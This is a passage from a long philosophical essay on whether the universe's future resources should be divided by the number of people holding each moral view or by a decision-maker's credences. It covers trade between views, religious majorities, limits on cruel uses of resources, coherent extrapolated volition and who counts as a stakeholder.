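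Forethought finds contracts an unreliable solution to the problem. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one eccentric can block it. If it needs only 90% of people, each person hopes that enough others will sign without her. In one simple model, 100 million people can each promise a dollar on the condition that 90% of them sign, and each signer would get $900 of value for her dollar. Even so, the contract has only about a 0.001% chance of taking effect. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

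The authors therefore favour spreading power widely and letting a government tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. They concede that some people will pay for things they don't care about and that a minority's favourite goods may get no funding.

In the pooled version of the headcount rule, trustees control the shares, so no owner can spend hers on copies. Suppose the 200 million total utilitarians in the four-view example have the same preferences as the galaxy owners, with happy lives as the shared good. If each spends her two galaxies on copies, she gets a value of 2,000. If trustees spend the whole pool of 400 million galaxies on happy lives, she gets 400 million, or 200,000 times as much. She might well vote for pooling, even though she would spend her own share on copies if she could. This is a better argument for pooling than the complaint that people would waste their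 shares, because it rests on what the owners themselves want.

Pooling does not always benefit a view's adherents. If the view had only 500 adherents, pooling would give each of them a value of 1,000 instead of 2,000, so they would be right to refuse. A view's adherents may also be the wrong group to pool. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to her nation 100 times as much as something all humanity values. She would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people, because the smaller group is a tenth of the size but its aim is worth 100 times as much to her. Trustees for four separate views might similarly provide a different good for each view and neglect something that everybody wants.

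The argument also assumes that people will give more if cooperation makes their giving do more good. Forethought notes that people today seem to give away a fairly fixed fraction of their money, however much good it would do. If that continues, cooperation would not change how much they spend on shared goods. The earlier calculation for the per-person version, in which most people devoted 10% of their shares to moral aims, would stand. If people do respond to how much good their giving does, the fraction could rise to almost 100% under a tax and stay near zero without one.

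The credence rule has no such problem, since it assigns resources to moral views and leaves nothing for private wishes. Its defenders could count this as an advantage, but a person who wanted a small share of future resources for herself would get it only if some moral view recommended giving it to her.

### The four views after trade

The common-sense welfare view is the most clearly satiable of the four views in the example. If comfortable lives need as few resources as Bostrom and Shulman's 99.99% split assumes, this view's share is far more than enough under either rule.

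Under total utilitarianism, value is linear in resources and doesn't depend on location, so its adherents would happily take the distant galaxies. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even people who agree on classical utilitarianism could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If so, total utilitarians would be several groups with linear views, competing for the same galaxies.

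The other two views could concern only Earth or extend into space. *Stratified Utopia* uses religion as an example of values that cannot spread outwards, because a replica elsewhere could not replace Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. A believer who thinks God should be honoured everywhere would disagree. A nature-lover may care about Earth's forests and reefs, or may want whole galaxies left untouched.

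The next table shows how the distant resources would be divided after trade, depending on which views want them. It assumes a competitive market and the 100-to-1 preferences used earlier. Views that prefer nearby resources sell all their distant ones, and the other views buy these in proportion to their starting shares.

| Views that want the distant galaxies | Division under the headcount rule | Division under the credence rule | Gap |
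|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism only | Utilitarian 100% | Utilitarian 100% | 0% |
| Total utilitarianism and nature-centred | Utilitarian 20%, nature 80% | Utilitarian 71%, nature 29% | 51% |
| Total utilitarianism and religious | Utilitarian 4%, religious 96% | Utilitarian 91%, religious 9% | 87% |
| All except common-sense welfare | Utilitarian 3%, nature 12%, religious 85% | Utilitarian 67%, nature 27%, religious 7% | 78% |

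If only total utilitarians want the distant galaxies, they get all of them under either rule, although they start with 2% under headcount and 50% under credence. The 2% is uncomfortably close to the minimum of about 1%, and is enough only if the other views' trustees don't bargain as a block. The rules would still divide nearby resources differently, with the religious view getting 56% under headcount and 10% under credence. That might not matter for views that a few billion stars can satisfy, but it would matter a great deal for anything that exists only once, such as a holy city.

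If the religious view is linear too, trade makes the choice of rule matter more. The gap between the two rules rises from 60% of the distant resources before trade to 87% after, or about 17 billion galaxies. This happens because the satiable views sell their distant resources, leaving two views whose relative sizes differ greatly between the rules.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because hardly anyone has had to decide what they would want done with a distant galaxy. A decision-maker can choose a rule without knowing this. If the first row is right, her choice does not affect the distant resources, so she can choose a rule for them as though one of the other rows were true.

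## Popular moral views that the decision-maker thinks are probably false

If moral views can trade, the choice of rule matters most when a popular view is linear and the decision-maker doubts it. In the four-view example, 55% of people hold the traditional religious view, but the decision-maker gives it 5% credence. Those figures are invented, but real ones suggest a gap of about the same size.

### Believers and philosophers

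Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, based on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers.

Nobody has published a decision-maker's credences, but Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 18.9% accept or lean towards theism and 67.0% accept or lean towards atheism.

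Suppose a decision-maker adopts 18.9% as her credence in religion and spreads it over the world's religions in proportion to their size. Each religion then gets about a quarter of its headcount share:

| Group | Share by headcount | Share by credence, using the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 7.2% |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 6.4% |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| All other religions | 6.5% | 1.6% |
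| No religion | 24.2% | 81.1% |

The gap between the two columns is 57%, or 11.4 billion galaxies. A 5% credence in a religion with about two billion followers therefore roughly matches the poll. That credence may even be too high, since someone can believe in God but doubt every religion's account of what God wants.

Both columns are rough. Pew's sources mostly record people's stated religion, if any, and someone who answers "Hindu" or "Christian" may have quite secular views about how distant galaxies should be used. The headcount column therefore probably overstates support for religious uses of the future.

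The poll is only a proxy for credence, because it measures how many people accept a claim, not how probable they think it is. If the theists are on average 90% sure and everyone else gives theism a 15% chance, the average credence is 29%. The sample is also geographically skewed. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* describes the respondents as mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, whereas 99% of Hindus live in the Asia-Pacific region and more Christians live in sub-Saharan Africa than anywhere else. Nor can a poll show that the majority is right, although Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers often cite such polls to justify which views to take seriously.

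The same philosophers' answers do not support the decision-maker's 50% credence in total utilitarianism either. Asked about theories of right action, 37.0% favoured virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology (which centres on duties and rights) and 30.6% consequentialism, of which total utilitarianism is only one kind. Respondents could pick more than one theory. A decision-maker whose credences matched these answers would seriously doubt all three theories as well as religion.

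### What the believers could complain of

On the theory of equal claims, the merit of a person's beliefs doesn't affect the size of their share, just as nobody loses a vote for having foolish reasons. In the four-view example, the credence rule gives 1 billion galaxies to the aims of 5.5 billion religious people, or 0.18 galaxies each, and 10 billion to the aims of 200 million total utilitarians, or 50 each. A utilitarian's share is therefore 275 times a religious person's.

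Defenders of the credence rule would say that this calculation is wrong about who benefits. The 10 billion galaxies go to producing happy lives, and the people who live them need not be utilitarians. That is a fair reply to the objection that the rule enriches a sect, but it doesn't answer the believer who complains that she had no say in what happens to something that was partly hers.

Her complaint could also be about domination. Political philosophers in the republican tradition say that a person is dominated when someone else, even someone kind, can interfere with her choices at will and without answering to her. A decision-maker who cuts a majority's share because she finds its beliefs implausible has this kind of power. The billions of people in that majority can't vote her out or appeal her decision, so they can only try to change her mind.

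But giving the religious view 55% would not by itself end the domination. If the decision-maker could take the galaxies back whenever she liked, its adherents would still depend on her will. They need an entitlement that binds her, and a share based on her credences can't provide one unless she has fixed those credences permanently. Someone might also doubt that control over galaxies a billion light years away is control over anybody's life, since the believers could all live exactly as they wish on Earth. So the domination argument is strongest for resources near home, and for distant ones it adds little to the claim that they belong to everyone.

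Secular readers may find the argument more intuitive if they imagine a religious decision-maker. By Pew's figures, a decision-maker picked at random from the world's population would have about a 75% chance of identifying with a religion. If she were 95% certain of Islam, the credence rule would leave 5% of the universe for all other views, although about 74% of people are not Muslims.

Some people defend a share for religion on the ground that religious aims need few resources. Many of these aims concern particular places, families and congregations. Bostrom and Shulman guess that 0.01% of resources could go most of the way towards satisfying ordinary human wishes, which include a good many of these aims. This is a good reason to give a doubted view something, but a poor reason to give it 55%, since 5% is already 500 times 0.01%. And if the view is linear, giving it a large share takes a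 lot of resources from other views. Either way, the argument supports only a floor, and the case for anything above the floor has to come from people's claims. Bostrom and Shulman also propose that religious values have some influence on events, but they offer all their propositions tentatively, and this one is as compatible with 5% as with 55%.

### Waste and moral mistakes

The argument against a large share is that resources spent on a false view are wasted. Suppose that exactly one of the four views is correct. The chance that a given galaxy ends up serving the correct view is

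Σ (share of view i × cᵢ)

Under the headcount rule, the decision-maker expects the correct moral view to receive 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.50, or about 14%, of resources, with the other 86% going to false views. Under the credence rule, the correct view's expected share is about 36%.

The credence rule still wastes 64%, whereas giving everything to total utilitarianism would waste only 50%. The usual defence of not giving it everything is that each theory she takes seriously is due a fair share. But then both rules sacrifice some expected value for fairness, the credence rule to theories and the adherents rule to people. People, unlike theories, can resent being left out, so someone willing to waste resources for fairness seems to have more reason to be fair to people.

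"Wasted" is also too strong if views overlap. An atheist disagrees with believers about a fact, but can still value much of what they would build. Suppose that a galaxy used as the religious or the common-sense welfare view recommends contains a tenth as much wellbeing as one designed to maximize it. By total utilitarian standards, the headcount division then achieves 11% of the possible value instead of 2%, and the credence division 53% instead of 50%. This makes the credence division about 5 times as good as the headcount division, instead of 25 times. The headcount division still loses 89% of the possible value.

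Popular views have been terribly wrong before, which is another argument against deferring to them. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and the surviving literature of Greece and Rome contains hardly any calls to abolish slavery. Dale and Saad (*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*) think humanity's moral track record is bad enough that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

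Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. Favouring one's own group is a plausible example. It would have helped our ancestors survive whether or not members of the group matter more than outsiders, so the fact that almost everyone feels inclined to do it is no evidence that it is right.

Neither argument clearly favours the credence rule. Aristotle was about as expert as anyone of his time, and a credence rule based on his credences would have given abolitionism almost nothing. The decision-maker has the same ancestors as everyone else, so evolution may have distorted her intuitions too. The historical record does show that a wide consensus can be badly mistaken, which counts against any rule that allocates all resources at once on the basis of present opinions, including hers.

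### Morality as a bid for status

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, worry that most people adopt whatever moral beliefs earn approval in their own group and then experience those beliefs as plain facts. On this account, only a small minority are unsure of their moral beliefs and eager to correct them, though philosophers tend to picture people in general that way. Marie Stopes, whom many people still admire for her campaign for birth control, also called it an urgent duty of the community to stop people she judged unfit from becoming parents. If morality works like this, a technology that faithfully served everybody's moral views might produce something dreadful. People could use their shares of future resources to create replicas of their enemies and punish them, or to create populations of inferiors to dominate. Some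 of those who worry about this say that part of them fears such a future more than extinction.

One reply is that philosophers also seek status, in a group that rewards different opinions. If status-seeking is a reason to discount the religious view, it is also a reason to discount the decision-maker's enthusiasm for total utilitarianism. To use this worry to support the credence rule, someone would have to show that her group rewards people for finding mistakes and that other groups don't. Groups tend to believe this about themselves, and it may be true of some.

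Others reply that people exaggerate how much they care about strangers' conduct. Someone who denounces sin everywhere might be content with a good life among like-minded neighbours and never use any resources to punish anybody. I think this is true of many people, but there are enough exceptions to matter. Governments have gone to great trouble to police what people worship and whom they sleep with, which suggests that some people would use their share of resources to do the same.

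A decision-maker may fear that giving resources to popular moral views she thinks are probably false will lead to waste or cruelty. She can guard against cruelty without shrinking anyone's share by restricting what people may do with it.

### Limits on harmful uses

Under either rule, some of the resources could be used to hurt people. Dividing by number of adherents could give billions of galaxies to people who want sinners punished, and dividing by credence could give millions to a retributive view that nobody holds. A ban on cruelty would therefore have to apply under both rules.

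A participant in the debate about status proposed a formal way to keep interference out of the division. Let xᵢ be everything person i experiences, let x₋ᵢ be everything other people experience, and let uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) be how good the whole arrangement is by her standards. Replace this with

vᵢ(xᵢ) = the highest value of uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) over all possible x₋ᵢ

The replacement preferences score each person's own experiences as if everyone else's were already as she would like. Suppose a zealot gives 10 points to worshipping freely and 5 to the suffering of heretics. Under the replacement, he scores 15 if he worships freely and 5 if he doesn't, whatever happens to the heretics, so their suffering has no effect on the bargaining. People then bargain a second time using their real preferences, and the first result stands if they don't reach a new agreement. The heretics would suffer only if they agreed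 to it in exchange for something they wanted more.

The device protects the heretics but not the beings inside the zealot's share. If the zealot wants to watch a replica of a heretic suffer, the first round counts that preference in full, because watching is one of his own experiences. A rule requiring consent for replicas would stop him from copying a living heretic, but he could still invent a new one.

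So any adequate limit has to cover what people do with their own shares. Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to monitor even privately owned computers, because someone could create, imprison and torture digital minds there without anyone noticing. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They would allow contented digital actors to play characters who suffer, which might let the zealot watch suffering portrayed without anyone being harmed. Inspection would be much harder on the other side of the universe, which is a reason to build the limits into whatever leaves Earth.

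Consent is too weak a test for which uses of resources to forbid, because a cruel owner could design minds that approve of their own misery. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

Someone still has to set the limits. If a majority does, it may forbid things that hurt nobody. Many people have thought homosexuality wrong wherever it happens, and would have called a ban on it a limit on harm. If the decision-maker sets the limits, she can use her credences to decide what counts as harm, for instance by ruling that raising children in a religion she thinks is false harms them. The religion's adherents might then keep their 55% share but be unable to use it for most of what they wanted.

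The line is hard to draw for punishment and for wild nature. Of the philosophers PhilPapers polled on capital punishment, 75.1% said it was impermissible and 17.7% permissible, yet governments that practise it regard it as justice. A galaxy full of forests would contain many animals that starve or get eaten, and a limit on suffering strict enough to stop the zealot might also stop the nature-lover. In the same poll, 50.7% favoured a non-anthropocentric environmental ethics, so the decision-maker can't dismiss the nature-lover's view as fringe.

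The best available answer is to forbid only what adherents of nearly all the views would forbid. In the discussion under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, one commenter expects people to eventually agree on questions like whether to enslave someone, and thinks they can settle many others by living different lives. Such limits would forbid slavery and torture but would not restrict worship. No such list is neutral, though, and a first-century version would have omitted slavery. Its writers should therefore keep it short, apply it to every share, including the share of the decision-maker's favourite view, and let later generations add to it.

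Limits like these answer the most serious objections to the headcount rule. They don't prevent waste, because devoting a galaxy to a god who doesn't exist hurts nobody. A total utilitarian may reject this distinction between harm and waste, because on her view failing to create a happy life is as bad as preventing one. But she would then have to say that a galaxy of contented worshippers is a moral disaster because it could be happier, and very few people in any tradition would accept that as a reason to limit what others do.

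### When few people hold the view she favours

In the four-view example, total utilitarianism is in the opposite position from the religious view, with 2% of the people and 50% of the credence. Its adherents might argue that they should take more than their number entitles them to. After all, the few people who opposed slavery when almost everyone accepted it were right, and the world would have been better if they had got their way.

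The abolitionists are a weaker precedent than they seem for giving a minority a larger share of resources. They were entitled to stop slaveholders from owning people, and a limit on harmful uses would have done that, but their case doesn't show that they were entitled to more land. A minority of any size that is right about a wrong done to someone has a reason to seek a prohibition that binds everybody. But if it claims other people's galaxies because it thinks it knows a better use for them, it would be taking from people who have done nothing wrong.

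For the reasons behind the self-restraint argument, its members also can't rely on their own confidence, and they would frighten everyone else. A utilitarian who followed the theory to its conclusion might want to use the atoms in living people's bodies to make happier minds. Non-utilitarians would reasonably see a project with that aim as a threat, and might fight it even if it promised to stop at half the universe.

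The minority wouldn't need to take anything if trade would bring it nearly all the distant galaxies. If the religious view is linear, trade won't do this, and the extra 48 percentage points would have to come from people who would mind losing them. The credence rule transfers the most from popular views to unpopular ones when the losers mind most. Someone confident that the stakes were high enough might still accept that. But she should admit that she is overriding the claims of billions of people because she thinks they are wrong, and that a devout decision-maker could do the same to her.

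## Counting the views people have or the views they would have after reflection

A decision-maker who thinks a popular view is false may also think its adherents would give it up if they knew more. She could then count the opinions people would have after reflection, and so give the view a small share even while dividing resources by number of adherents. The headcount formula does not specify which opinions to count, and nᵢ, the number of people who hold view i, depends on when they are asked and how much they have thought about the question.

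### What a survey would find

Some of the moral opinions people state rest on factual mistakes. Forethought points out that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A survey that counted them as holding different moral views would misdescribe at least one of them.

Other opinions come from social pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and it is hard to tell how much of that change came from reflection.

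People have no opinion on many questions. Few have considered whether it is good to create extra happy people, though this is a major difference between the common-sense welfare view and total utilitarianism in the four-view example. Suppose that 3 billion of the 3.5 billion people who hold the common-sense view have never thought about it. If further thought turned all of them into total utilitarians, total utilitarianism's headcount share would rise from 2% to 32%, and the common-sense view's would fall from 35% to 5%. The wording of a poll might sway many of them either way.

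### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for using idealized views is the goal that Yudkowsky set for a powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the essay behind the self-restraint argument. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what she would want under better conditions. The AI would do this for humanity roughly as follows:

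1. It models each person's mind in enough detail to predict how her opinions would change.
2. It predicts what she would want if she knew more, as Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
3. It predicts what she would want if she thought faster or more intelligently. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
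4. It takes account of the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. The AI would predict the wishes of a less hateful Fred, who would be horrified by the plan.
5. It predicts how people would influence each other as they learned and matured together, since nobody forms opinions alone.
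6. It acts where the resulting wishes agree, and leaves options open where it cannot predict what people would decide.
7. It works out whether people, after all this, would approve of the procedure itself, and changes or abandons the procedure if they would not.

Agreement in the sixth step depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky thinks that a weak and self-contradictory wish of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear wish of 10%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the predicted wishes are hard to explain to people today. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody now could understand, the AI should not urge anyone to eat it, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.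 If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had mixed the task of designing a good place for people to live with that of designing a procedure for finding out where they want to live, and he now wanted only the procedure. He also thought that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the rules completely, because otherwise people would have to compromise even about how to stop compromising. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends the goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims. The AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree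 about much else.

This procedure produces one decision for everybody, so it does not divide resources. To divide them by a headcount of idealized views, one could keep the first five steps and then give each view a share equal to the fraction of people who end up holding it. Yudkowsky considered a related arrangement, in which the AI gives each individual her own extrapolated wish, but rejected it as a starting point. He reasoned that people deciding together could later choose to divide everything among individuals, but once each person controls a separate share, they could never jointly change the rules of the division.

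He admits that deciding together is also risky. If only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness or fairness, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create minds and torture them, or vote to exclude the 20%. Separate shares would at least protect the minority from exclusion. In the four-view example, a collective decision could leave total utilitarianism with nothing, but a headcount would still give it 2% even if reflection changed nobody's mind.

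### Many ways to reflect

Reflection can take many forms, and someone has to choose one. Forethought lists some of the choices: how a person resolves contradictions among her values, how much weight she gives to intuitions relative to simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far her views may move from her original ones.

The order in which someone learns things may matter too. Critics of idealization imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If there are no moral truths apart from what people would value on reflection, no further fact determines which description is right.

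Each person could choose how to reflect, but people can be as conflicted about that as about anything else, and some would choose a method that protected their present beliefs from challenge. Letting a person's idealized self choose is circular, because we would already need to know how she should reflect to know what that self would choose.

Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable procedures could settle on different results, and that the programmers' choices may have a huge effect. He would allow them at least three attempts if the result looks unacceptable, but he condemns anyone who shops around for a result she likes. Suppose each attempt would lead all of humanity to one of the four views, with equal chances. With three attempts, a programmer who secretly wanted one of them would get it with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, instead of 25%. The headcount rule appealed partly because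 the decision-maker's own opinions have so little effect on the result, but idealizing the views restores much of her influence.

### People who disown their idealized selves

Some people will not want a headcount to replace their current views with the ones they would hold after reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea senseless, expect reflection to leave their opinions unchanged, or see their idealized self as alien and unwelcome. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after ages of impartial thought she would spend the money on strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway. Others would accept only reflection that takes their religion or environmentalism for granted. Forethought compares them to politicians, who hire advisers to carry out their programme rather than question it.

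The more complete the idealization, the stranger its results may be. No human brain could hold all the relevant information, so the critics imagine a person whose idealized self has a brain the size of a galaxy. This idealized self wants to fill space with tiny mirrors and intricate patterns of light, which are probably not conscious, and it cannot explain to her why they matter. She would prefer a world of puppies playing on grass, but it tells her that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, she would agree if she went through the same process, but she would also agree after sufficiently thorough brainwashing.

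Yudkowsky expects a milder version of this conflict whatever happens. An American of 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 appalling, and interracial marriage would have repelled even most abolitionists. He thinks any good future will include something that would horrify people today. But he denies that the outcome of his procedure would have moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

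Defenders of idealization can reply that it serves aims people already have. Fred would be glad to get box B. A believer who wants to honour God as God actually wishes has a similar reason to listen to a better-informed version of herself, because her view includes claims about the world that could be false. Someone who simply loves wild forests may not be making a factual mistake, and more information might not change that love. Idealization therefore puts the traditional religious view at more risk than the nature-centred one, but it also offers the religious view more if its claims are true, because atheists would then be the ones who are mistaken.

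### A formula for partial convergence

Nobody can observe the views people would have after reflection, so someone has to predict them. Yudkowsky thinks rough predictions might be enough. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. But he worries that a model of a person detailed enough to be accurate might itself be a conscious person, and that a ban on such models could bias the predictions.

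A simple model shows how prediction affects the shares. Suppose that exactly one view is correct, and that reflection brings a fraction λ of each view's adherents to it and leaves everyone else where they are. If view i is the correct one, its share after reflection is λ + (1 − λ) × nᵢ/N. If it is false, its share is only (1 − λ) × nᵢ/N. The decision-maker's credence that it is correct is cᵢ, so from her point of view

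expected share of view i = λ × cᵢ + (1 − λ) × nᵢ/N

If λ = 0, this is the plain headcount. If λ = 1, the expected share equals her credence, but the actual share is all or nothing, because everyone ends up holding the correct view. With λ = 0.5, the four-view example could turn out in four ways:

| If the correct view is | Decision-maker's credence | Traditional religious | Common-sense welfare | Nature-centred | Total utilitarianism |
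|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional religious | 5% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Common-sense welfare | 25% | 27.5% | 67.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Nature-centred | 20% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 54% | 1% |
| Total utilitarianism | 50% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 4% | 51% |
| *Expected share* | | 30% | 30% | 14% | 26% |

The expected shares are the same as under an equal mixture of headcount and credence. But the decision-maker expects the correct view to receive only about 25% of the resources if she divides them now according to that mixture, and about 57% if she waits until people have reflected and then counts, because their opinions will have moved towards the truth. Under the credence rule, she expects it to receive 36%. By her own standards, counting after real reflection does better than the credence rule if λ is above about 25%, and better than giving everything to her favourite view if λ is above about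 42%.

She therefore has a strong reason to wait for people to reflect instead of predicting the result herself. Her own prediction would mostly reproduce her own opinions. With λ = 0.5, a religious believer who is certain of her view would predict a share of 77.5% for it, and equally certain adherents of the other three views would predict 67.5%, 54% and 51% for theirs, which adds up to 250% of the universe.

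Such overconfidence could help to keep the peace, since every group might accept a procedure that it expects to win. Yudkowsky imagines his al-Qaeda programmers accepting the extrapolation of all humanity partly because they expect everyone to come to accept Islam. The agreement would then have to hold even after every group but one had been disappointed.

The model also shows why some groups would avoid reflection. If half of everyone else reflects and moves to the correct view while adherents of the religious view refuse to reflect, the religious view's expected share rises from 30% to 56%. A confident believer would see no loss in refusing, because if her view is correct, reflection would not have changed her mind.

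All of this assumes that people who change their minds move towards the truth. Suppose instead that reflection brings half of humanity to a single view, but accidents of the procedure determine which one, with equal chances for each of the four. The correct view's expected share is then only about 20% of the resources, well below the 36% it would get under the credence rule.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

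The best historical evidence for convergence is that many societies have changed in the same direction. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as countries industrialise and then develop knowledge-based economies, people's values shift from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. Attitudes to slavery, civil rights and women have improved over the last few hundred years, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies.

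Forethought thinks the spread of liberal values is weak evidence that reflection leads people to the truth. The spread may be an accident, and might not have happened if China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage when human labour no longer has economic value. Or countries may have conformed because it made trade easier and war less likely. People's approval of the change doesn't show that it was an improvement either. If two societies swapped values, both would probably believe they had made progress.

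Past progress also depended heavily on people who could protest against their own treatment. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise protests. Neither can people who do not exist yet, and someone could design digital minds that never complain.

A total utilitarian could regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. Forethought calculates that the United States would have more than a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. If total utilitarianism is correct, the last two centuries are in this respect poor evidence that people's opinions move towards the truth.

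Forethought also argues that more reflection would make people's moral views diverge. In its analogy, two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may not be. This assumes that they have no common destination. If both were walking to the same city, a longer walk would bring them closer together. So the argument depends on whether anything draws people towards the same moral view as they reflect.

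If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they could make people's views converge after reflection. But Forethought expects most people to find the truth strange, and thinks they might learn it without caring about it. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, they might avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, nothing outside people's own starting points makes their views converge.

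Many people expect that humans would converge on the same moral views after reflection, but that aliens or AI systems would not join them. Forethought finds this less plausible than it sounds, because shared human nature is too vague to settle exactly what the best future contains. It takes more seriously the possibilities that hardly anyone would converge and that many humans, aliens and AI systems would all reach the same views.

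The argument from vagueness is stronger against a precise consensus than against a rough one. A headcount over four broad views needs only rough agreement, but a linear view needs precise agreement, since two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best will compete for the same galaxies. If reflection scattered half of humanity across thousands of new, narrow views, each of the original four would get half its headcount share, and the other half of the universe would go to views with tiny shares.

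Reflection would probably correct many factual errors, including some that support large moral disagreements, but there is little evidence that it would settle disagreements about basic values. A reasonable λ is therefore well above 0 for disputes that depend on facts, but it is much more doubtful that this holds for other disputes. A decision-maker who is unsure of λ can use her average estimate, because the expected share is linear in λ. If she gives a 30% chance to everyone converging on the correct view and a 70% chance to nobody changing their mind, her average λ is 0.3, and the expected shares are 40%, 32%, 11.6% and 16.4%.

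### Whether idealizing still respects people

On the theory of equal claims, the quality of a person's beliefs does not affect her share, but counting idealized views makes it matter again. If Romeo owes Abram $20, he cannot repay him by spending the money as a wiser Abram would have liked. If a decision-maker gives a religious woman's galaxies to total utilitarianism because a model predicts that she would eventually accept it, she loses as much control as she would under the credence rule, and she is also told that this is what she really wanted.

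Yudkowsky accepts this objection when humans do the predicting. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to an AI, partly because human predictions are so unreliable and people are so inclined to meddle. But an election official who could predict every vote perfectly would still have no right to cancel the election, so unreliability is only part of the problem.

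A reader of the essay told Yudkowsky that a minority should have power over its own members even if everyone else's extrapolated wishes went against it. Yudkowsky replied that building in such a right would impose one person's philosophy on humanity. The reader has the stronger argument when resources can be divided, because people can control their own shares without controlling anyone else's. Yudkowsky's worry is harder to answer for choices that affect everyone.

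Counting only people's actual views would also fail them. Someone whose hasty survey answer permanently decided how two galaxies would be used could fairly complain that nobody had told her what she was choosing. In ancient Rome, a count of the views people would have had after reflection might have found far more opponents of slavery than a count of their actual views.

The decision-maker can meet much of this complaint while leaving the decision with each person. She could delay irreversible uses of the galaxies, offer everyone information and advice, and tell people what they would probably come to think and why. Each person could accept or reject the prediction, and she would count views once people had reflected as much as they wanted. Under Yudkowsky's distinction between prevention and promotion, a strong prediction of regret might justify a longer delay, but it would not justify giving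 someone's share to another view.

A drawback of this arrangement is that many people may never reflect much, so λ might stay close to zero by the decision-maker's standards. It also cannot help people who are unable to reflect or answer, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. Someone would still have to predict their views, or decide that they have none to count.

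## Which beings are counted

The headcount formula divides by N, the number of beings counted, but does not define which beings count. Infants, people with advanced dementia, animals, the dead and people who do not exist yet cannot say how distant galaxies should be used. Some choices about whom to include change the shares far more than adding a floor or taking a square root does.

### Why a vote cannot settle the register

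Political philosophers call the question of who is entitled to take part in a decision the boundary problem. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) gives the example of a treaty about Northern Ireland. The people entitled to approve it might be the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic together. A Unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about this. They couldn't settle it by a vote, because they would first have to agree on who could vote.

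The political theorist F. G. Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot settle who should take part in a decision. If the people affected by a decision should make it, someone must first decide who is affected. The people affected by that earlier decision should presumably make it too, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot be the only source of legitimate government.

Arrhenius replies that Whelan confuses two questions. Which people a decision affects depends on their interests and on what the decision would do to them, which is a matter for theory and evidence. Similarly, utilitarians do not work out what wellbeing is by asking which definition would maximize it. Arrhenius also notes in passing that the regress would stop once everybody was included.

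His reply shows that there can be a correct register, but someone still has to work out what it is. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) makes this point about AI systems that are meant to follow society's combined moral views. A being has standing if its views are included in the combination. Designers cannot leave the AI to work out who has standing, because the answer would depend on whom it consulted first. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

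### Whom a distant galaxy affects

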